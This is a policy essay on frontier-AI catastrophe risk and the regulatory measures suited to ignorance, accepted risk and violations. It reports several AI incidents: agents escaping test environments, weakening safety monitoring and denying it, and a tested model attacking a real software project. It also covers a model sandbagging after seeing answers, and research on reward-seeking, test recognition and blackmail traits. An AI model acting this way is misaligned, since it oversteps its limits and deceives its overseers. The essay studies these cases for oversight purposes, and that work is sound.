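The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, had a similar accident in the same month. It was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Because the institute has no product to sell, the accident suggests that competition is not necessary for this kind of mistake, although this is only one case and public bodies have deadlines too.

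*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. A simple warning, the easiest precaution available, would therefore probably have failed. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The model behaved badly, but the institute had chosen to give it a live internet connection.

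Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic described the effects of these incidents as minimal, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

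Nobody could have made money from the false tip, so it doesn't fit the amoral calculator model well. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so it evidently could have run them without access earlier. It may have kept the connection because it saw little danger, or because tests on the real internet are more informative. A rule requiring developers to review what their agents do online would have been more likely to catch the tip than a penalty for sending false tips.

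The June breach of an Australian Medicare data portal by an OpenAI agent is the hardest incident to judge. Australia's prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age. It happened between the first sightings in May and the restart in July. If OpenAI's managers knew about the breach before the restart, the company's explanation of the Hugging Face attack becomes much less convincing. If they found it later while searching old records, it is another example of poor monitoring. Separately, OpenAI did not tell Australia until September, and if it knew earlier, a fine for late notice could have shortened the delay.

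The cases closest to an unknown hazard came last. In October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. California cites the episode in its suit, as Boone notes. OpenAI already had a strong reason to protect its monitoring, because it had just named better monitoring as part of its response to the July attack. A larger penalty would have given it another reason, but OpenAI still would not have known why the agents did it.

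| Incident | What people knew beforehand | Who knew | Rule broken, if any | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | Agents had contacted one another and reached the internet | An internal team in May and on-call staff in June, but apparently not the leaders who handled the outage | Disputed; California alleges unfair competition and public nuisance | Poor communication, perhaps after executives accepted weak monitoring |
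| Claude's actions on real websites, including the police tip | Models sometimes work around restrictions | AI researchers generally; Anthropic was slow to notice the tip | No clear breach by the company | Weak oversight of agents with live internet access |
| UK AI Security Institute test, July | The model had internet access and no cyber safeguards | The institute's testers | No clear breach | A badly chosen test setup and a model that attacked real targets |
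| Medicare portal breach, June | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly computer-crime or privacy law | Probably the same weak containment as in July |
| Agents weakening OpenAI's monitoring | Agents often persist past obstacles | OpenAI's researchers | No clear breach | Unknown; OpenAI cannot fully explain the behavior |

The judgments in the last column rest on incomplete evidence. That evidence probably favors the companies, which chose most of what the public knows about these incidents. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune, while California says the company admitted to more than 80 losses of control, though the two counts may use different definitions. A company that picks its own examples can favor those that look like surprises or honest mistakes over those in which a manager was told of the risk and went ahead. The main evidence that OpenAI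 accepted a risk, the emails to its executives, came from a newspaper.

None of these events was a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have died, and the companies may have taken risks in a test that they would not take with a model running a power grid. But even if managers became more careful as the stakes rose, a report of a much deadlier fault could still fail to reach them, just as the on-call staff's findings failed to reach the leaders who needed them in July.

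## Ignorance or accepted risk as the likelier source of an AI catastrophe

A catastrophe could begin as the Hugging Face intrusion did, with AI agents getting out of a test. It could also begin with a customer who wants to kill people, or with a dozen companies whose products are each safe on their own. Different people would have to recognize the danger in each case, and punishing the developer would be more useful in some cases than in others.

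In 2019, most writers on AI risk distinguished accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, from misuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and competition surrounding a technology. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one disputed account, this helped cause the First World War, even though the trains ran as intended.

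### Three routes to catastrophe

A fine can influence only the people who decide how to train, test and contain an AI system, not a system that has escaped their control. To prevent the disaster, those people would have to realize in time that their own model might escape. They might break no rule by going ahead, since California's law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model and Europe's research exemption may cover one that never goes on sale. A sanction would help prevent the disaster only if it made them take a precaution that worked.

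Misuse looks much more like an ordinary compliance problem. Someone who uses a model to build a biological weapon knows what he is doing and is committing a serious crime. The developer also knows of the danger, because legislators have named it and companies test for it, but it does not know which users are dangerous. A penalty can push the developer to block dangerous requests, check its customers and protect the model from theft.

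A fine might make one AI developer more careful, but it would not stop a company in a country without such fines from building a similar model. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues noted in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one or two years. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies.

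Harm from many actors' combined choices is the hardest kind to treat as a violation. Suppose twelve electricity grids each use a different company's model, and every model obeys stop orders and has passed every test. During a cold week, all twelve models try to import power from neighboring grids at once, overloading the lines between them. The blackout is as bad as one caused by a model that ignores its operators, but none of the developers made a faulty product. To prevent it, someone would have had to study how the models behaved together, and probably no law required anyone to do that.

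Competition can also make each developer take more risk than it would take alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that changing one actor's behavior may then leave the overall risk much the same. If ten developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6 percent. If one developer closes down, that chance falls only to 8.6 percent, and it may fall less if the developer's staff and customers move to the other nine. If all ten halve their risk, it falls to 4.9 percent.

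Competition can contribute to what first looks like a purely technical accident. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a sensitive one would make the car look worse than its rivals. Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit at the time.

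This example is more encouraging for sanctions than the word "structural" suggests, because the engineers knew they had switched off the brake and a rule against doing so could have influenced them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say governments often change such pressures through regulation and liability, which apply to every competitor in a country. They consider the problem harder between countries, because no authority governs them.

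Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation even harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments based on climate change, in which a group can avert a disaster only by contributing enough money together. When the players do not know where the threshold for disaster is, or how bad the disaster would be, contributions collapse, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI developers do not know how capable a model has to be before they can no longer control it, so each of them could understand the danger and keep going.

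### What developers do not understand about training

The case for ignorance as a likely source of catastrophe starts with the difficulty of predicting what a new model can do, which Anderljung and colleagues called the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". They observed that models' overall performance improved fairly smoothly as developers used more computing power and data, but that particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, sometimes seemed to appear suddenly. They acknowledged that researchers disputed how sudden these jumps were.

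Developers can miss dangerous abilities even without sudden jumps, because a general-purpose model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them all. Users also discover abilities after release. For instance, they found that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems. Giving a model a search engine or another tool can have a similar effect without changing the model itself. A developer might therefore release a model that passed every test and learn a year later that it had become dangerous.

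More recent research concerns what a model will try to do. Much of it studies reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. In December 2026, researchers from the safety lab Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for measuring why some traits spread during this training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, observes that discussion of the question still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. Developers have been using reinforcement learning on their most capable models with little more than informal reasoning about which traits it would spread.

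Training can spread a trait that the developer never meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model where reward depends only on the quality of an action. A second trait doesn't affect reward but tends to occur in high-quality actions, so it becomes more common during training. If the trait tends to occur in low-quality actions, it becomes rarer, and if no action has it at the start, training cannot change it.

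This could happen quickly. Suppose that 20 percent of a model's answers show an unwanted habit, and that those answers score 0.8 on average while the others score 0.5. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their scores, the habit appears in 29 percent of answers after one round and 96 percent after ten. Real training is more complicated, but the developer in this example could watch the scores rise without noticing the habit.

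Researchers worry about reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever the grader seems likely to reward, even when users or developers want something else. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. Working out what the grader will reward can help a model with both chess problems and tax returns, unlike a trick that works only for chess. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from another toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it was very rare at the start. If this is right, a developer could make reward-seeking more likely simply by training its model on a wider range of useful work.

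Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model optimizing for a high score behaves the same as one optimizing for helpfulness whenever the grader rewards helpful behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and a company leadership that preferred honesty; for the other, they reversed these preferences.

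In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87 percent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Later versions also generally followed the preferences described for the grader more closely on coding tasks. When the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, the models' behavior changed comparatively little over the run.

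These were not the models that OpenAI sold, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The effect also may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt, made during a training course, to replicate it in an open model called Olmo 3. This suggests that a developer cannot assume its own model either has or lacks the trait, though one failed replication on a different model does not refute the result for o3.

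A model's bad habits can also be hard to remove even when they are known. Engineers often train a new model on answers written by an older "teacher" model, so an obvious remedy is to delete the teacher's bad answers first. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that this often works surprisingly poorly. With colleagues at Google DeepMind, they studied several unwanted traits in a version of the company's Gemini model, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced these two traits mainly to the teacher but did not know which features of the filtered data passed them on.

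Researchers also have trouble predicting what a model will do in situations unlike its training. Because the field lacked a principled way to make such predictions, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested agents from more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Apollo Research wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it was moving its main effort from testing current models to studying how bad behavior arises, because tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

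Together, these studies are strong evidence that developers do not understand the mechanisms, but much weaker evidence that they are unaware of the danger, since staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write several of the studies.

### What leaders and staff expect

The leaders of the main AI companies have warned about catastrophe for years. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity is unusually high, but Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes an AI division, said in 2024 that the chance might be 10 or 20 percent.

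These figures are personal judgments. No company derived them from tests, and other experts consider them far too high. They are still good evidence of what the speakers believe, and it is hard to call someone who believes them unaware that AI could be dangerous.

These leaders may still consider each release fairly safe. If the total risk is 10 percent and comes equally from 100 major releases by all the companies, each release carries a risk of about 0.1 percent. Avoiding a $10 billion penalty would then justify spending at most $10 million on precautions per release. A leader may also think that more reckless companies would build the technology anyway, so staying in the race makes the world safer. That belief may be right or merely self-serving, but a leader who acts on it is knowingly accepting a risk.

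Many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their strongest internal models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that drew on more than two dozen sources. Faisal (2026), summarizing that report in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, writes that the sources described the most advanced models as difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even during internal testing. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful models.

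The sources were anonymous, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to a reporter. They also disagreed, with some insiders saying they thought the problem was fixable. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. So the report does not show that either company has decided to take a risk that its staff consider unacceptable. But after an accident with one of these models, either company would find it difficult to claim that nobody there had foreseen it.

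People can worry about future models without being alarmed by present ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), a post adapted from a document for an internal Anthropic audience, evhub judged most current models to be pretty well aligned, meaning that their behavior broadly fitted human values, but was very worried about later ones. A company whose staff share this view might find nothing seriously wrong with each model it releases and still expect trouble eventually.

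On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites statements by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

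The warnings help the plaintiffs show that the companies recognized a danger, but not that any particular model was unsafe. The plaintiffs must also persuade the court that developing such models is an unfair business practice, although no statute written for AI forbids it. The suit may also make other executives less candid about catastrophic risk, because keeping quiet would give plaintiffs less to quote.

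### A danger known in general and unknown in detail

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word "accident" is misleading because it makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable when it might be an obvious risk that people failed to take seriously. In the comments, he added that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Several readers replied that people often blame someone for an accident. One of them, Rob Bensinger, opposed replacing the word with "recklessness" because researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was not about them.

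Krueger is right that an event can be unintended and still come from a risk somebody chose to take, whatever one calls it. Bensinger's point also matters, because a penalty aimed at reckless people may not worry an executive who sees himself as careful.

The four levels of knowledge in the grid example concerned one fault. With frontier AI, decision-makers can be at several levels at once. They may know that a powerful model could escape control, suspect that reinforcement learning encourages bad habits, and have no idea that their newest model ignores stop orders after several weeks. They are ignorant of that fault but have accepted the risk that some such fault exists, usually without breaking any rule.

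This mixture of ignorance and accepted risk seems the most likely background to a loss-of-control disaster. Complete ignorance is less plausible because the companies' own researchers keep publishing on the danger. A deliberate violation is possible, but there are few rules against dangerous models. Accepted risk is even more likely in cases of misuse, since developers already know what kinds of weapon to worry about, although they may be surprised by what a model can do or how an attacker gets around a safeguard. In cases of collective harm, companies may well understand that they are racing but be unable to foresee the outcome.

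The available counts can't test these judgments because they record how documents present risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository, first released in 2024, is probably the best-known attempt to classify AI risks by cause. Its compilers searched the academic literature and consulted experts to find existing lists of risks. The first version drew 777 risks from 43 documents and classified each by how the document presented it. About 35 percent were presented as intentional and 37 percent as unintentional, and the rest were unclear or covered both.

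Those percentages show what people have written about, not how likely each risk is. If a document divides misuse into ten kinds of attack but treats loss of control as a single item, misuse is counted ten times and loss of control once. Popular subjects also count for more because they appear in many documents. The database gives an unfair hiring decision the same weight as human extinction.

The repository's categories also do not separate ignorance from accepted risk. If a release committee approved a model knowing it had a one-in-500 chance of causing a blackout, the blackout would still count as unintentional because the committee did not want it, just as if the committee had known nothing of the risk. The repository also records intentional acts by AI systems as well as by people, so a model that deliberately disabled its monitoring could appear as an intentional cause even if its developer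 had not foreseen it.

### Precautions against an unnamed fault

Penalties could help to prevent a catastrophe even if nobody knows how it would happen, because a company can take some precautions without knowing which fault it is guarding against. It can keep a model disconnected from the internet, limit what the model can control, monitor its behavior, or wait until researchers understand the model better.

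Suppose a company thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its new model will cause a catastrophe through some fault that nobody has yet described. The penalty would be $10 billion, and the company is certain that it would have to pay and could afford to. Its options might look like this:

| Precaution | Cost to the company | Believed fall in the risk | Average saving in penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
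| Test for faults that researchers have already described | $2 million | None | $0 |
| Contain the model better | $40 million | 1 percentage point | $100 million |
| Study the model for six more months | $1 billion | 0.5 points | $50 million |
| Never use the model | $5 billion | 2 points | $200 million |

The company will pay for better containment even though it does not know what fault it is containing. It will wait six months only if the penalty exceeds $200 billion. The threshold is this high because most of the cost of waiting comes from losing customers to rivals. If every rival had to wait too, the delay might cost only $100 million, and a penalty above $20 billion would be enough. When a penalty seems useless against an unknown fault, the reason may therefore be competition, which a government can address.

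Developers have already taken precautions against behavior they could not fully explain. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October, and OpenAI stopped all use of its main internal model after the July break-in. Engels and Nanda found that deleting certain prompts from the training data did not stop Gemini from attempting blackmail or confusing the date, but having a different teacher model answer those prompts did. The fix worked even though nobody knew exactly which features of the data had caused the problems.

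More testing is a less dependable precaution. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognized a test of reward-seeking and chose the answer they expected the testers to approve of. They also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A company that responded to a larger penalty by running twice as many ordinary tests could become more confident without becoming safer. But Højmark and colleagues' method revealed a difference that ordinary tests would miss, so better tests may help more than additional ones.

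Containment can also fail. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July through unreported software flaws, and a more capable model would presumably find such flaws more easily. As with the cut-off in the grid example, the penalty needed rises as the company's confidence in containment falls, and no penalty is enough if the company expects containment to achieve nothing.

The employees in Mills's report may be close to that position with the strongest internal models. Keeping such a model off the market would reduce the danger from customers, but Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. According to Faisal's summary, researchers have not yet found a reliable technical solution. If they do not find one, the company can only choose whether to train and run the model at all. At the costs in the table, a penalty would have to exceed $250 billion to make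 the company give up the model, and it would have to influence the decision before the model was running.

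## Which measures fit each cause

A government that needs a $250 billion penalty to influence a company is probably using the wrong measure. Other measures cost less and take effect earlier, but each addresses only some of the reasons companies do dangerous things. A developer can cheat on one rule, misunderstand another and take a risk that the law allows, all around the same time, so a regulator will usually need several measures at once.

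### Violations for profit

If a company breaks a rule for profit, the obvious remedy is to take the profit away. Skipping the six-week stop test would be worth $102 million to the grid developer, mostly in profits from launching sooner. A fine of three times the gain would deter any company that put its chance of getting caught above one in three. But someone has to estimate the gain, and the developer's lawyers would argue that launching six weeks sooner earned almost nothing. The best evidence against them may be the company's own sales forecasts. Europe's maximum fines rise with turnover, which is easier to measure but may have little to do with what the company gained.

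Better detection allows smaller fines. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records that companies make as events happen. A log that the test software copies to the regulator every night is much harder to fake than a report written a month later. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), an essay by a California senator, favors a legal requirement for independent monitors inside AI companies. These monitors would see more than visiting inspectors, but after years of working beside a company's staff, they may start to treat its deadlines as their own.

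A fine on the company may also fail to punish the person who made the decision. Shareholders pay it, while the executive who ordered the early launch may have collected a bonus and left. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives of public companies to certify their financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. An executive at an AI company could similarly certify that the stop test ran for six weeks on the version about to go on sale. The executive can check that fact, whereas a certificate that the model is "safe" would be little more than an opinion.

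The evidence for personal liability is weaker than its popularity suggests. Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed nursing-home owners and found that those who saw jail as a more severe penalty did not comply any better. Executives who are liable for what they know have a reason not to ask about problems, so their duty should include reading the log before signing. Careful people may also refuse to be safety chief if that is the person who might go to prison.

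### Badly run companies

An inspector might find that the alarm on the grid model's cut-off goes to an engineer who left in March. If the company were fined, its managers would know that something was wrong, but an order to staff the night shift by Friday, followed by an unannounced drill at three in the morning, would be more likely to fix it. The drill is important because a badly run company may sincerely report a repair that nobody has made. Studies suggest that workplace inspections backed by possible penalties modestly reduce injuries.

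Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have recently agreed to hire outside auditors. In September 2026 they signed a White House accord on AI safety, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also writes that the country is keeping a self-regulatory system. The accord originally had no dates, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since accepted deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have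 an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These measures suit an organizationally incompetent firm fairly well. An auditor could have asked why OpenAI was not monitoring its hacking tests, and a safety team that received every alarm could have connected what one group saw in May with what the on-call staff saw in June. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that dismissed its auditor in February would break a promise but probably not the law. The standards are also internal, so an auditor might confirm only that the grid developer ran its three-day test correctly.

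*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) recommends that governments accredit the auditors, review their reports and sometimes conduct audits themselves. The paper takes a useful precedent from banking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed the imaginary recessions they used to test their own finances. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve began to set the scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to estimate the effects. An AI regulator could similarly decide how long a stop test lasts and let the developer run it.

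Some controls must act faster than an audit can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That would have been valuable in July, but it only helps if someone decides to use it, and on June 27 the on-call staff saw the agents' activity and advised against stopping. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Regulators enforcing such a law should also send occasional false alarms and time the staff's response.

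If the controls do not work, the regulator can suspend the activity until they do. OpenAI itself paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after one of them gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. A suspension protects the public even if the managers never understand what they did wrong, and it gives them a strong reason to make repairs quickly. But the company alone should not decide when the repairs are good enough. OpenAI made that decision itself in July, and its agents soon regained access to the internet.

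### Disputed rules

If a developer will not send its test records to the regulator because it distrusts the regulator's computers, the regulator could offer to read them on the company's premises. If several companies raise the same objection, the regulator could rewrite the rule.

AI rules will probably need frequent revision. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in ineffective policies but waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of a rule that became outdated. Many laws and proposals used thresholds based on individual models, and some of these thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, although those were plainly among the most advanced. Ball would regulate the companies instead, including their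 internal models and research practices. A developer that complained about such a model-based threshold would have had a valid objection, even if it also had selfish reasons.

Companies may use every consultation to weaken the rules. A regulator can limit this by making the company comply while the argument continues, or by asking it to propose an alternative that protects the public equally well. Ball suggests handling disagreement differently, by having government authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Each body would use its own methods, and developers could choose among them. An unreasonable body would lose customers, but a strict one might too. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they would have to be very good, because catastrophes are rare and a lax certifier could have a perfect record for years.

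### Hazards that somebody else has seen

If another company, a university or an engineer in the next building already knows about the hazard, the remedy is to get that information to the developer. A central office could collect reports of near misses, as NASA does for aviation, and send warnings to every developer. It should also require a named person at each company to confirm what the company has done about each warning, because the warning from Davis-Besse existed on paper for more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island and did not prevent it.

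Suppose such an office had existed in May 2026 and OpenAI had reported that agents given impossible tasks were finding ways onto the internet. A warning in June might have led OpenAI's leaders to look at their tests again. It might also have reached the UK AI Security Institute before its accident in July. Developers may hesitate to exchange such information directly because, as Ball notes, this could break antitrust law. A third party would avoid the problem. Since a description of how agents escaped could help an attacker, the office could tell developers immediately and publish the technical details after they had made repairs.

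An investigation can find problems that a company failed to notice and so could not report. METR's investigators kept to questions that OpenAI had agreed to. A public investigator would need the power to choose its own questions, demand emails, interview staff and publish without the company's permission. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents while a separate agency enforces the rules, and the law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. People may speak more openly to an investigator who is not trying to punish them.

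Separating investigation from punishment also has a drawback. The Chemical Safety Board could only recommend broader rules on reactive chemicals, and OSHA did not have to adopt them. An AI regulator could be given 90 days to accept each recommendation or explain publicly why not. Finding experts would also be difficult, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for AI companies. The government would have to pay competitive salaries, or borrow experts and disclose their ties to the companies.

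### Hazards that nobody has seen

Exploratory testing means looking for faults without a list of what to check. The grid developer might run its model for months, give it unusual weather data and let outsiders try to make it fail. A regulator can require a minimum amount of this work, but it can count the hours more easily than it can judge whether the testers made a serious effort.

Even a developer that tests sincerely needs many runs to show that failures are rare. If the grid model obeys its stop orders in 40 six-week runs, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the model would disobey in fewer than about 7 percent of such runs. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 500, the developer would need about 1,500 runs without a failure, which would cost $3 billion at $2 million each. Simulations might be much cheaper, but their results would apply to the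 real grid only if they resembled it closely and the model did not behave better because it recognized a test.

Tests will miss things, so a staged release is meant to keep the first accident small. The model might first run the grid of one island, with engineers ready to take over, and move to a larger region three months later. The developer and the regulator would agree beforehand on what would halt the expansion, such as a stop order that takes more than ten seconds to work. Otherwise the staff may come to accept each longer delay as normal, as NASA's engineers did with booster damage.

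Ayobami would apply the same principle to development. A promise that a company "may pause development if necessary" leaves too much to its discretion, so regulators should set the response to each level of risk in advance. For example, if a model might reach the highest risk level before its next evaluation and adequate safeguards do not exist, the developer would have to stop developing it.

Staged release works less well for some of the worst dangers. A model that could escape its developer's control might do so on the first island. The twelve grid models overload the lines between them only in the last stage, so the earlier stages would not reveal that danger.

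The third measure is to require permission, and to give it only after the developer has argued convincingly, with evidence, that the system is safe. Engineers call this a safety case. A safety case for the grid model might claim that operators can disconnect it within 30 seconds even if it does not follow their instructions, because the cut-off runs on separate equipment and staff have rehearsed using it every month. If that is true, the operators are protected against many faults that nobody has identified. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. This should make its decisions more careful, but a company that reviews its own safety case still has a commercial interest in accepting it.

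An outside reviewer may be no better informed. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the Nimrod's safety case was riddled with errors and had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. Prior government approval of an AI model could give the same false assurance, and customers might reasonably take fewer precautions of their own as a result.

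This seems a better reason to limit approvals than to abandon them. Even a regulator who knows no more than the developer has no launch date to meet, and can refuse permission because nobody knows enough. The regulator can also approve a narrow use, such as three weeks of continuous running on one grid until June, and state which dangers nobody has tested for. Approval should not release the developer from liability for accidents, because the developer would then have less reason to keep looking for faults. Ball's proposal would protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection may be a fair exchange for certification in cases of misuse, where certifiers know roughly what to look for, but extending it to loss of control would be much riskier.

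### Risks that are known and lawful

If a release committee knowingly accepts a one-in-500 annual chance of a blackout, no sanction applies until a rule forbids taking that risk. The legislature could set a maximum level of risk, but the committee would probably then find a way to lower its estimate to, say, one in 5,000. The legislature could more easily ban something visible, such as running a grid with a model that has no independent cut-off.

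Companies sometimes restrain themselves without a rule requiring it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training.) The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Nobody can check such an estimate, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's own systems safer.

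Competition can also lead a company to relax its own safeguards. Ayobami points out that a 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival developed, or nearly developed, a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. A common rule would remove that reason for lowering them, at least among the companies it covered.

Congress now has three serious proposals for such rules, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

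| Proposal | Who would check models | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Lack of government approval, which every advanced model would need |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet government safety standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | A government order against a dangerous model; the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |

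The MONITOR Act best fits hazards that nobody has identified, since the government could withhold approval without proving that a model was dangerous. SAFE AI does more to address lawful risks. It would cover models that companies use only internally, and its regulator could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would bring civil penalties. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It could help with hazards unknown to the firm, but more of the risks that firms accept would remain lawful.

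A limit on the growth of capabilities would be hard to enforce. Developers can't always predict what a model will be able to do, so a company could exceed the limit by accident. Limits on computing power are easier to measure, but new training methods can make them obsolete. Delay is a more immediate problem. SAFE AI would provide emergency powers to halt models almost at once, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. Any national limit would also leave foreign developers free to continue.

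### Compulsory insurance

If a regulator cannot specify what makes a grid model safe, the law could require the developer to buy insurance and make it strictly liable for any blackout the model causes. The insurer would then have to work out which precautions matter. The SAFE AI Act would do part of this by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Suppose an insurer covers the first $20 billion of damage from a blackout. Without the cut-off, the yearly risk is 2 percent and the insurer expects to pay $400 million a year. With it, the risk is 0.5 percent and the expected payment falls to $100 million. If the insurer passes on the saving, a $40 million cut-off lowers the developer's premium by $300 million a year. But if the insurer underestimated both risks by a factor of 100, it would offer a discount of only $3 million, and the developer would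 not install the cut-off.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a company takes less care because somebody else will pay for the damage. In a December 2025 paper, Trout gives two conditions for insurers to do enough to overcome this. First, something must already be making companies too careless, such as competition, overconfidence or an inability to pay for the harm they cause. Otherwise, insurance will have little to correct. Second, the insurer must be willing and able to influence its customers. It can base each company's premium on that company's risk, leave the company to pay part of any loss, inspect it, and refuse cover if it ignores safety standards. Some insurers also pay for safety research.

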